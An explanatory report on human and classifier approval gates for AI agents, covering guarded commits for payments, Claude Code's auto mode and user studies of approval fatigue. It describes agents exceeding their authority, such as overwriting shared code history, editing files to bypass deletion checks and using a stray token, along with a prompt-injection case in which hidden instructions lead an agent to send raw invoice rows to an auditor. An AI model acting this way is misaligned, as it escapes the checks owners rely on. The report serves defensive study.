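- **Coverage of the path:** The workflow must have passed through the right gate for the route it took. A £1,240 payment that reached the adapter by the bookkeeper's route fails, although a person approved it. The workflow software supplies the record of the route, never the language model.
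- **Pinned rules and ledger:** When the payment process starts, the software fixes which version of the approval rules applies and which earlier ledger entries count. The decision must rest on those same versions.
- **Identity of the content:** The payment's hash must match the hash in the approval record. If the reviewer edited the payment, the record contains hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result can go out.
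- **Safe reuse or automation:** If nobody reviewed this particular payment, an earlier decision or an automatic rule must cover it under strict conditions.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the payment. Each approval also works only once per transaction.

Pinning the rules lets an auditor see later which rules the owner had to follow at the time. But if the owner tightens the rules at noon, a payment that began in the morning still falls under the old ones. A firm that changes its rules because of a fraud warning should therefore cancel anything already waiting.

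### A supplier payment with new bank details

Changing bank details is a common way to steal from businesses. In business email compromise, criminals impersonate a supplier or colleague by email, often to redirect a payment. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, puts 2025 losses from this fraud at $3 billion. Payment software can make the fraud easier. Oracle's *EAP*, a support note from 2021, describes a fault in its PeopleSoft accounting software that left a payment approved after someone changed the supplier's bank account.

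In an invented case, the lamp shop's agent prepares a payment of £1,240 for glass shades, and the owner approves it at 10:15. At 14:30 the agent receives an email in the supplier's name with new bank details and changes the payment to match. At 16:00 the agent asks the adapter to pay.

| Field | Approval record, 10:15 | Payment request, 16:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Arden Glass, no. 2291 | Arden Glass, no. 2291 |
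| Amount | £1,240.00 | £1,240.00 |
| Bank account | Ending 4471 | Ending 9038 |
| Content hash | Begins 7c1e | Begins b05a |
| Approval rules | Version 3 | Version 3 |
| Path | Invoice, order match, owner's gate | Invoice, order match, owner's gate |
| Evidence | Invoice, order and supplier's details as the owner saw them | Not yet reviewed |

The rules and the path match, but the hashes differ, so the adapter blocks the payment and the workflow sends it back to the owner. The hash shows only that something has changed, but the software can use the stored snapshot to show the owner both account numbers. The owner can phone the supplier on a number from an old invoice. If the change is genuine, the owner approves the new version and the ledger gains a second record. The first record stays in the ledger but can't release the new payment.

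This works only if the bank account is part of the hashed content. If the request contains just the supplier's name and the bank looks up the account later, the hashes match and the money goes to the new account.

If the email had arrived at 9:00, the owner might have approved the account ending 9038, and the adapter would have paid it. As Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge, a valid record doesn't prove that the reviewer made the right decision.

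Banks already use a simpler version of this idea. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a chapter of European payment rules, requires the code that a customer uses to confirm an online payment to be specific to the amount and the payee, and to become invalid if either changes.

### When an old approval can count again

Guarded commits allow an earlier approval to cover a new request under three conditions. Both requests must fall under the same version of the approval rules, their circumstances must match exactly after the software puts them in standard form, and the original reviewer must still have the authority to approve. The software then writes a new ledger record that points to the original decision. A reuse can't be based on an earlier reuse.

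The difficult part is deciding which circumstances have to match. If the lamp shop compared only the supplier's name, last month's approval for £300 could release a payment of £3,000 this month. If it also compared the invoice number, it would almost never reuse an approval.

A firm can also write a rule that skips review for a class of cases, such as releases of code changes that affect only documentation. It must first specify which cases the rule covers, what the automatic checks test and miss, and how to undo a mistake.

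### Tests on synthetic plans and old records

Bindschaedler and colleagues first tested the program that checks whether a workflow's plan has the right gates. They generated 999 plans, some with a deliberate fault: a missing gate, the wrong kind of gate or a gate that covered only some routes. The program accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. This is encouraging evidence that the program works as designed, but the researchers wrote both the plans and the faults, and they didn't test the design in a running business. They also left out loops, such as retrying a failed step. Someone must convert a loop into a fixed sequence before the program can check it.

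They then replayed 271,035 public records of human decisions. The recalculated hash matched in all 252,386 records that included the content itself. This confirms that the stored content could be reproduced exactly, which is a minimum requirement for an audit.

The more informative part of the replay measured how many human reviews the software could have skipped and how often its decision would have differed from the person's. The records covered code changes written by AI agents, machine translations that people edited before publication on Wikipedia, and suggestions from a writing assistant.

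| Measure | Code changes | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Reviews avoided, reuse only | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement across all records, reuse only | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Reviews avoided, reuse and rules | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% (no rule) |
| Disagreement across all records, reuse and rules | 0.1% | 10.6% | 27.6% (no rule) |
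| Disagreement among avoided reviews, reuse and rules | About 1% | About 42% | About 38% |

The last row matters most when deciding whether to let software skip a review. For writing suggestions, the disagreement rate is 27.6% across all records, but every disagreement comes from the 72% of reviews that the software skipped. In more than a third of those, the software's answer would have differed from the person's. One likely reason is that the software compared the preceding text and the prompt template but not the suggestion itself, and a writer may well accept one suggestion and reject another at the same point in a draft.

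The translation rule did worse. It skipped review for short passages from low-risk sources that passed checks on glossary terms and structure. People had made a different decision in about 63% of the cases it added, sometimes because they smoothed awkward wording or moved phrases. The ledger showed that the extra disagreement came from this rule, so a firm with such a record could find and remove a bad rule.

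Disagreements include cases where an editor improves an acceptable sentence, so not all of them are mistakes. The figures also don't transfer directly to payments, because most supplier invoices have a new number and amount. Exact reuse would probably be about as rare for invoices as for code changes.

Replay can't show how the design would perform in live use. No agent tried to get around the adapter, and no reviewer used an approval screen. The old records contained no proof of who had authority to approve, so the researchers assigned valid, missing and expired credentials artificially. They also didn't compare the design with an existing system such as GitHub's own review rules. It is therefore unknown whether guarded commits would prevent more harm than a well-built ordinary gate, or how much they would slow people down.

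### Keeping the payment key away from the agent

The separate credential is the most valuable part for a small firm to copy, because without it an agent can bypass every other check. Many firms probably don't have one. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe exposing keys directly to the agent's process as the dominant arrangement. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many agent frameworks guide developers to store keys unencrypted in the program's settings.

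Some payment providers now offer a ready-made alternative. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes how a firm can tag an API key, a credential for programs, as belonging to an agent. By default, Stripe holds refunds, payouts and outbound payments requested with that key until a reviewer approves them, then carries out the approved action itself. Requests expire after 14 days. Even a sole trader can use this, because Stripe treats the agent's key as a separate requester. The lamp shop could put its refunds behind this gate, provided its agent can't find an ordinary key the way the agent at PocketOS found a stray token.

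Mercury, a US business-banking service, offers two ways for software to make payments. According to Mercury's *Send Money*, one pays immediately and skips the firm's approval rules, while the other holds the payment until someone other than the access token's creator approves it. A firm can limit its agent's token to the second route. But Mercury's *Request to send money* shows that such a request identifies the recipient by a reference number rather than a bank account, which is the weak point in the Arden Glass example. The firm should deny the agent permission to edit recipients, and test what happens if someone changes a recipient's details while a payment is awaiting approval.

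The details also differ between ways of connecting to the same provider. Through the workflow tool Make, an agent can only draft payments, and a person must authorise them in Revolut Business, according to Revolut's *What are draft payments and how do they work with Make?* Revolut's *Mistake in a sample draft payment on Make* adds that nobody can edit the amount or destination of such a draft, so correcting an error means deleting it and starting again. Revolut's direct connection for software is looser. A program can update a payment in a draft before a person sends it, according to Revolut's *Payment drafts*, so the owner could send a different amount from the one they read earlier unless they check again.

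### Making an edit void the approval

The rule that an edit cancels the approval is also worth copying. Some bill-payment tools include it. Alaan's *SuperPay* sends an approved bill back for review if someone changes the amount or the bank account, but not if they change an internal note. BILL, another bill-payment service, describes how to restart the whole approval chain manually by removing all the approvers and adding them back. Staff may forget to do this when they are busy.

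A firm that uses a general workflow tool can add a check just before the payment step, comparing the amount and account number with a copy saved at approval. It doesn't need a hash to compare two short fields. The copy must be stored where the agent can't edit it, or the agent could change both versions.

The rule should cover only edits that matter. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared checks on database operations such as restarting a job or deleting a file. A check that blocked the action whenever the record's version number had changed stopped 80% of the 1,600 harmless cases. A check on the fields that determined safety stopped none of them. It also blocked every unsafe action it was designed to catch, but missed all five extra hazards that the researchers had left outside its rules. The researchers chose the mix of changes, so a firm shouldn't expect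 the same 80% in its own work. Still, voiding an approval because someone corrected a typo in a note creates needless requests and adds to approval fatigue.

For supplier payments, the list could start with the payee, amount, currency and bank account. Software should save those values at approval rather than rely on the model to repeat them later. When Zheng and colleagues relied on version numbers that the models supplied, unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of decisions, mostly because some models gave the wrong number.

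Firms that write software can get much of this from GitHub. GitHub records the exact set of changes a reviewer approved and can dismiss the approval if that set changes, according to its *About protected branches*. The firm has to switch this on, and administrators are exempt from the rules by default.

### The parts that need engineers

To use a full guarded commit, someone must build and maintain the adapter, the ledger and the program that checks the route. They must also make sure there is no other path to the payment service, and handle failures such as a connection that drops after the adapter sends a payment. In that case, a retry could pay the supplier twice unless the payment service detects the duplicate. Anyone who takes control of the adapter or the ledger can defeat the design, so both need protection.

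Pinned rules and path checks are hard to justify for a firm with one workflow and one approver. They become more useful when several people can approve different amounts and the rules change often. A small firm can get part of the benefit by saving a dated PDF of the invoice and the approval request in a folder the agent can't edit. This won't block a wrong payment, but it will show what the owner approved.

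Reusing earlier approvals is the easiest part of the design to leave out. If the lamp shop pays the same rent to the same landlord each month, it can use a bank standing order, which fixes the amount and the account without an agent.

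## Claude Code: approving every action, then handing most approvals to a classifier

Tying an approval to one exact action, as guarded commits do, doesn't help if the person approves without reading the request. Some of the most detailed evidence on whether people read approval requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer.

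Claude Code used to ask before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). Users who tired of the questions could confine the agent to a sandbox, which took work to configure, or switch off the checks. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a third option, in which a classifier allows or blocks most of the riskier actions.

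Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). According to Anthropic's documentation from late November, it is now the starting mode on every plan for people using a current version in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users who had already chosen another default keep that default. A small firm that never touched the setting has probably gone from approving each command to approving very few, with only an on-screen notice of the change.

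### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of approval requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This suggests that many users were approving requests by reflex.

They may have been, but the approval rate can't prove it, and neither can n8n's 99% threshold. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are unwanted. A careful reviewer who rejects exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%, and so does a careless one who rejects 30 at random. If only two of the 1,000 are dangerous, catching both instead of neither lowers the rate by just 0.2 percentage points.

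Anthropic also compares individual requests with plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before it changes anything. Users reject 39% of plans. This is decent evidence that they don't approve everything they see, but a plan contains many choices that users might dislike, and rejecting it only sends the agent back to planning. A command to list the files in a folder gives them much less to object to, so some of the gap between 3% and 39% would exist even if users read both with equal care.

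Users' settings show that many remove the gate on purpose. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule, which lets matching shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that allow nearly as much. For example, a rule that allows every Python command also allows a Python script that deletes a folder. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

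Some of these users may have been working in a sandbox or on a project they could easily restore, so they weren't necessarily careless. But the settings show that a product can have an approval gate that many of its users have permanently opened. The 97% also excludes commands that an allow-rule lets through, since those never produce a request.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval mechanisms, found that most approval requests in commercial products are opaque, like those in Zhong and colleagues' reports, and show only a raw command. It also found that the usual remedies for approval fatigue either let the agent do more without asking or depend on someone having configured a sandbox correctly.

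### One dangerous command among the ordinary ones

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

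The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the counts for the other combinations of decisions can be found by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

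Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they stopped just six of the 116 commands it allowed. A person who saw just those 116 commands, without the dozens of harmless ones around them, might have done better, but the study didn't test that.

Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue and is the clearest measurement of it in the published data on Claude Code. The evidence is weaker because Anthropic didn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If the position wasn't random, the testers who saw the command after 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

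Fatigue can't be the main reason the testers did so badly, though. Even early on, they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may not have understood what they were reading, and others may not have cared. The code wasn't theirs, no customer depended on it, and their job was to get through the session. A shop owner who wrongly approves a refund loses the shop's own money, and knows the business in a way no tester could know a made-up project. People with something at stake would probably catch more than 13.6%, but we can't estimate how much more from this experiment.

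Anthropic also does not report false rejections by the testers or the classifier in the experiment. Readers therefore have to consider the 89% alongside error rates from other tests, which used different actions.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's other comparison uses real work, which addresses the objection that the stakes were artificial. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for how much harm the agent had done and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

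Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Treating this as the effect of the classifier has two problems. The first is that users chose their own mode. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, and in March Anthropic had told users that it was no substitute for careful review on high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed that advice would have used manual approval for work in which a bad command can wreck a live database.

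The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If they flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, the rates above would mean 63 seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with auto mode. These flagging rates are invented, and the true ones could just as well make auto mode look better than the published figures do.

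People working on their own projects, with their own data at risk, still approved actions that did serious damage, so having a stake in the result evidently isn't enough by itself to prevent harmful approvals.

### Which actions reach the classifier

Auto mode sorts each tool call into one of three tiers. Actions that only read, such as opening or searching a file, run immediately, as does anything the user's narrower allow-rules permit. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because programmers can undo them with version control, which keeps earlier copies. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and calls to outside services. Auto mode ignores the very broad allow-rules that many users had written, which would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

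The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, a second stage reasons before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier tool calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. But the classifier may then be unable to trace where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks job abc123, the classifier can't check whose job that is.

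When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval.

In March, Anthropic tested the system on two sets of real actions by its own employees' agents:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted |
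| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed most of the false rejections but let more bad actions through. Anthropic considered this a good trade because a tool that blocks one in 12 harmless actions would soon annoy people into switching it off.

The 17% is a rough estimate based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases were also all actions that an employee had rejected or somebody had flagged later, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

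In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, which the request didn't cover. Anthropic wrote that it had found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

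It also conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request. The August announcement instead compares auto mode with what a typical user does, and most of the evidence suggests that a typical user doesn't read every request carefully.

### What happens when the request is vague

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), researchers outside Anthropic, tested the classifier on harder cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine technical chores, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting stale files. Each request left some doubt about how far the agent should go, and similar-looking items nearby belonged to someone else or to a live system.

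Auto mode allowed 115 (81%) of the 142 actions that touched something they shouldn't have. File edits accounted for 51 of the 115, because they never went to the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting a stored item, it often edited the file that listed the items to remove the entry, which had the same effect. The classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

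Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately built their tasks around the boundary of what the user had authorised. Their result is still a useful warning for a firm that keeps business records in its project folder. If the lamp shop's price list is in that folder, the agent can overwrite every price without the classifier or the owner checking the change first. The shop can restore the old prices only if it uses version control or has a backup.

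A later test suggests that much of the problem was in the requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 128 tasks with a newer version of Claude Code. Its classifier blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 legitimate ones (37%), a difference that chance could easily explain. It was also inconsistent, blocking 14 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions on a second run and 8 on a third.

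Yang and colleagues then looked at why each action counted as out of scope. Across the three coding agents they tested, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the user had asked the agent to delete stale files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. A reviewer could not reliably enforce such a limit without already knowing it.

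So the researchers added one sentence to each request, naming whose items the agent could touch, in which environment and for which project. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8% and its false rejections from 42% to 2%. When the agents redid the tasks from the beginning with the extra sentence, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. The added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key, and a busy person will sometimes leave something out. But writing one sentence before the work starts takes much less effort than answering 50 questions during it.

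Neither test included human reviewers, so neither shows that people would have done better. The user who typed "clean up my old files" does have the advantage of knowing which files they meant, but that helps only if the approval request names the files and their owner, and the user reads it.

### Why practitioners stop reading

Programmers' own accounts suggest that they ration the attention they give to permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default.

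Some users skipped reading the requests to save time. One interviewee complained that the agent saves no time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Others had seen too many similar requests, including one who worried about permissions at first but eventually stopped caring. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. Deadlines also played a part. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

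Of the same people surveyed, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Some were less careful because they were working in a sandbox, which is a sensible reason.

These are self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media. People tend to overstate how carefully they read, and the 48% is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% catch rate. Both figures could be accurate if people read commands without understanding what they will do. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous request was also meant to appear among routine ones, so a tester who paid close attention only to surprising requests first had to notice that this one was surprising.

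Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool that learns from past decisions shouldn't treat 40 approvals of the same kind of action as permission to stop asking, because the person may have been tired or in a hurry.

Rejecting a request can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Looking for an alternative after a rejection is often helpful, but a Reject button doesn't show whether the user means "don't use that command" or "don't do this at all."

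### A few gates instead of hundreds

Anthropic's evidence is a good argument against asking a person to approve every command. It doesn't show how a person would handle three requests a day, each about a payment or a deletion and written in plain language. The testers reviewed a long stream of mostly harmless technical commands. Even their early catch rate of 17% came from that stream, so it doesn't measure how a rested reviewer would handle a rare and obviously important request.

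Selected gates may work better than approving every action, because users push back on plans and practitioners say they look harder at deletions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that sends more actions to a tiring reviewer can be less safe than one that sends fewer. This idea comes up again in the cost calculation for a twelve-person firm. None of this measures the catch rate at a firm with a handful of gates. Yan has at least tested people on office tasks rather than shell commands.

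In its August announcement, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its documentation also warns against using auto mode "as a replacement for review on sensitive operations".

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes customers who use auto mode but keep control of some actions themselves. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses it for all his coding but switches to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' work on his behalf, and he reads each review before it goes out. A cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every tool call himself when the agent is working on live systems. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages because he didn't want the agent contacting people for him. Anthropic picked these customers to promote the feature, so their experiences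 are weak evidence of how well it works in general. Their choice of gates is more informative, because they kept human review for live systems and for messages to other people, where mistakes are hard to undo.

Simon Willison, a programmer who has no part in the product, largely accepts the argument. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click OK every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but points out that an 89% catch rate lets 11% of dangerous commands run. He would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. For a small firm, that means narrow permissions and spending caps, which need no reviewer.

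A firm that stays in auto mode can still require a person's approval for chosen actions. Claude Code has "ask" rules, which prompt the user regardless of the classifier's decision, and "deny" rules, which block an action in every mode. A firm might require approval before the agent publishes the firm's website, and forbid it to delete the customer database. The rules match a command as the agent writes it, so they can miss the same action written differently, and the firm should test a few variations. Typing "don't publish until I've looked" into the chat is less reliable. The classifier treats that instruction as a reason to block, but context compaction can remove it, as happened with Summer Yue's instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

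With fewer approval prompts, users also see less of what the agent does. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Claude Code lists the actions that the classifier recently blocked, but the harmful mistakes will be among the actions it allowed, and users need a record of what the agent did to find them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents wanted lasting information of that kind, such as an audit log.

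## Two experiments with people approving an agent's office tasks

In Anthropic's study, the testers who let most of the dangerous commands through were reading them for a project that wasn't theirs. The owner of a small firm is more likely to be asked about an email, a purchase or a file. Two experiments from 2026 used requests like these. Yan compared three ways of dividing the decisions between a person, a model and rules written in advance. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) kept a person in charge of every decision and varied what the approval message showed.

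### A simulated day of 18 actions

Yan's 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a fictional assistant through one scripted day, in which it sorted an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up the travel plans. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions served those tasks. The other seven were excess actions, which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants saw each action described in plain words, with the amount, recipient or data involved.

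One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model had sorted all 18 actions before the study, so that eight ran automatically and ten went to the person for a decision. The third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside all four rules and ran automatically.

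| | Approve every action | Model screening | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent per person | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds, including writing the rules |

When people reviewed every action, 94.1% of the necessary actions still went ahead, so this group didn't get the best result by refusing everything. The figure was 96.9% with model screening and similarly high with standing rules.

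After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the screening group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The model sent all seven excess actions to the person, so every one that ran in the screening group had a human's approval. This made the test favourable to screening, because a model that missed some would have let them run without a person seeing them. Screening also removed eight harmless requests. People should have refused seven of the ten that remained, but they still approved nearly half of those seven. Deciding took only about two minutes for the whole day, too short to show whether fewer requests help a tired reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* predicts that they do, but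 it bases this on a mathematical model, not a study of people.

### Which excess actions people approved

Approval varied a good deal between actions. The last column covers only people whose rule for that kind of action was "ask", because the others received no request.

| Excess action | Approve every action | Model screening | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
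| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, and it's hard to say they were wrong. Someone about to travel might welcome the call, or the insurance, without having asked for it. The 59.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of harmful actions an owner would catch. Without the airport call, the refusal rate among people asked to approve every action would have been about 68%.

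It is more worrying that about a third of the people in the first two groups approved deleting the timesheet, even though the deletion was permanent and didn't help with the trip. They had no real timesheet to lose, so a real employee might be more careful.

### Why the standing rules blocked least

Most of the rules that participants wrote left the decision for later. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

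The "ask" rules turned 199 of the 245 excess actions into approval requests, of which people approved 133 (66.8%) and denied 66. The "allow" rules let another 15 actions run. The "never" rules blocked the remaining 31 without a request, bringing the total blocked to 97.

People who had written "ask" were more lenient than either of the other groups. In the other groups, people who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the excess ones, and people with model screening approved 46.1%. Selection could explain some of the difference, since the strictest people may have written "never" and so received no requests, leaving more lenient people to answer. But it can't explain all of it, because 60% of all excess actions in the rules group ran, even counting those that were blocked automatically.

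The approvals also didn't always match what people had said they wanted at the start. Before the simulated day, everyone answered questions about similar situations, such as whether an assistant should look through their financial accounts uninvited. In 56 cases, someone answered "never" to the matching question, then wrote "ask" as the rule and later received a request. They approved 24 of these requests. The particular request may have looked more reasonable than the general question, or people may have been approving requests without considering them, but Yan's study can't distinguish between these explanations.

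Another problem is that the rules group was only partly randomized. Yan assigned people to the three groups at random at first, then recruited more people into the rules group alone because it was too small. These later recruits made up 19 of its 35 members. They don't seem to have caused the result, since the gap was larger without them, at 25.0 points against approving everything and 19.0 against model screening.

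The original group is still oddly small. It had only 16 of the first 94 people, which would rarely happen by chance if people were assigned equally to the three groups. More people may have dropped out of this group because they had to fill in an extra form. If so, those who stayed might differ from the people in the other two groups in ways that the analysis can't correct for.

### Rules that settle a decision

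"Never" worked very well for private information. None of the day's tasks required it, so the ten people who chose "never" blocked 20 excess actions and no necessary ones. The other six "never" rules blocked 11 excess actions but also 11 necessary ones. For example, forbidding all spending to avoid buying a lounge pass also blocks the airport ride.

Yan suggests narrower rules that depend on the amount, the recipient, the purpose or the type of data. The lamp shop, for example, could let its agent email the glass supplier at the saved address but require approval for any new address. It could also forbid the agent from opening payroll files. Such rules leave people fewer decisions to make when they're busy, but Yan's participants couldn't write them, so the experiment doesn't show how much more the rules would block.

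Standing rules might also save more time in regular use than they did in the experiment. Participants spent about 98 of their 128.8 seconds answering requests and roughly 31 writing the rules, which an owner writes once and uses for months. If the pattern held, later days would take 98 seconds, compared with 142 for approving everything, but the saving would not be worthwhile if more unwanted actions got through.

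The software needs a way to match each tool to a rule. Yan also built a classifier that sorts tools into categories by name and description, but did not use it in the experiment with people. In a simulation, a "never" rule based on the classifier's labels missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. A shop with eight connected tools can avoid the classifier's errors by sorting the tools by hand, much as an n8n user chooses which tools to put behind a gate.

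Even a sensible approval rule works only if the product applies it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking when a permission was set to "Needs approval", and in one case it created an email draft. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, by contrast, asked about every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. These products change quickly, so an owner should try the "ask" setting on something harmless before relying on it.

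*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) instead proposes software that learns the rules from the user's past choices, so that the user has fewer decisions to make. Users can still make some decisions themselves and revoke permissions, and Yan's results are a reason to keep those options. Software trained on the choices of the people who wrote "ask" would have learned to read their private messages, because they approved that request 74% of the time.

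### An ordinary file that completes a forbidden result

The excess actions in Yan's experiment were visible in the request. Anyone who read "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" knew what the agent would do. Hossain and colleagues instead studied requests that look fine by themselves.

In the main example, an agent must reconcile a firm's supplier invoices and report to an outside auditor, who is allowed to receive "summary totals only". The agent reads a note from a supplier that contains hidden instructions. It follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

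Nothing in that request looks wrong. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and report.csv is an ordinary name for such a file. The request is forbidden only because of where the agent got the file's contents several steps earlier. A guarded commit might not help either, because the file the user approves is exactly the file that goes out.

An attacker isn't essential. An agent that misunderstood "totals" could build the same file by mistake, and the approval request would look the same.

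### Four versions of the approval screen

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each person one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, for 960 in total. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

The first screen gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details. The third also quoted the user's original instruction and listed everything the agent had done, in chronological order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the outcome. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. It didn't show whether this was allowed, so the reviewer still had to compare the transfer with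 the instruction.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, user's instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

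Harmful approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points between the first screen and the last. The third screen already had all the facts, so adding information accounts for 22.5 of those points and rearranging it accounts for the other 8.3.

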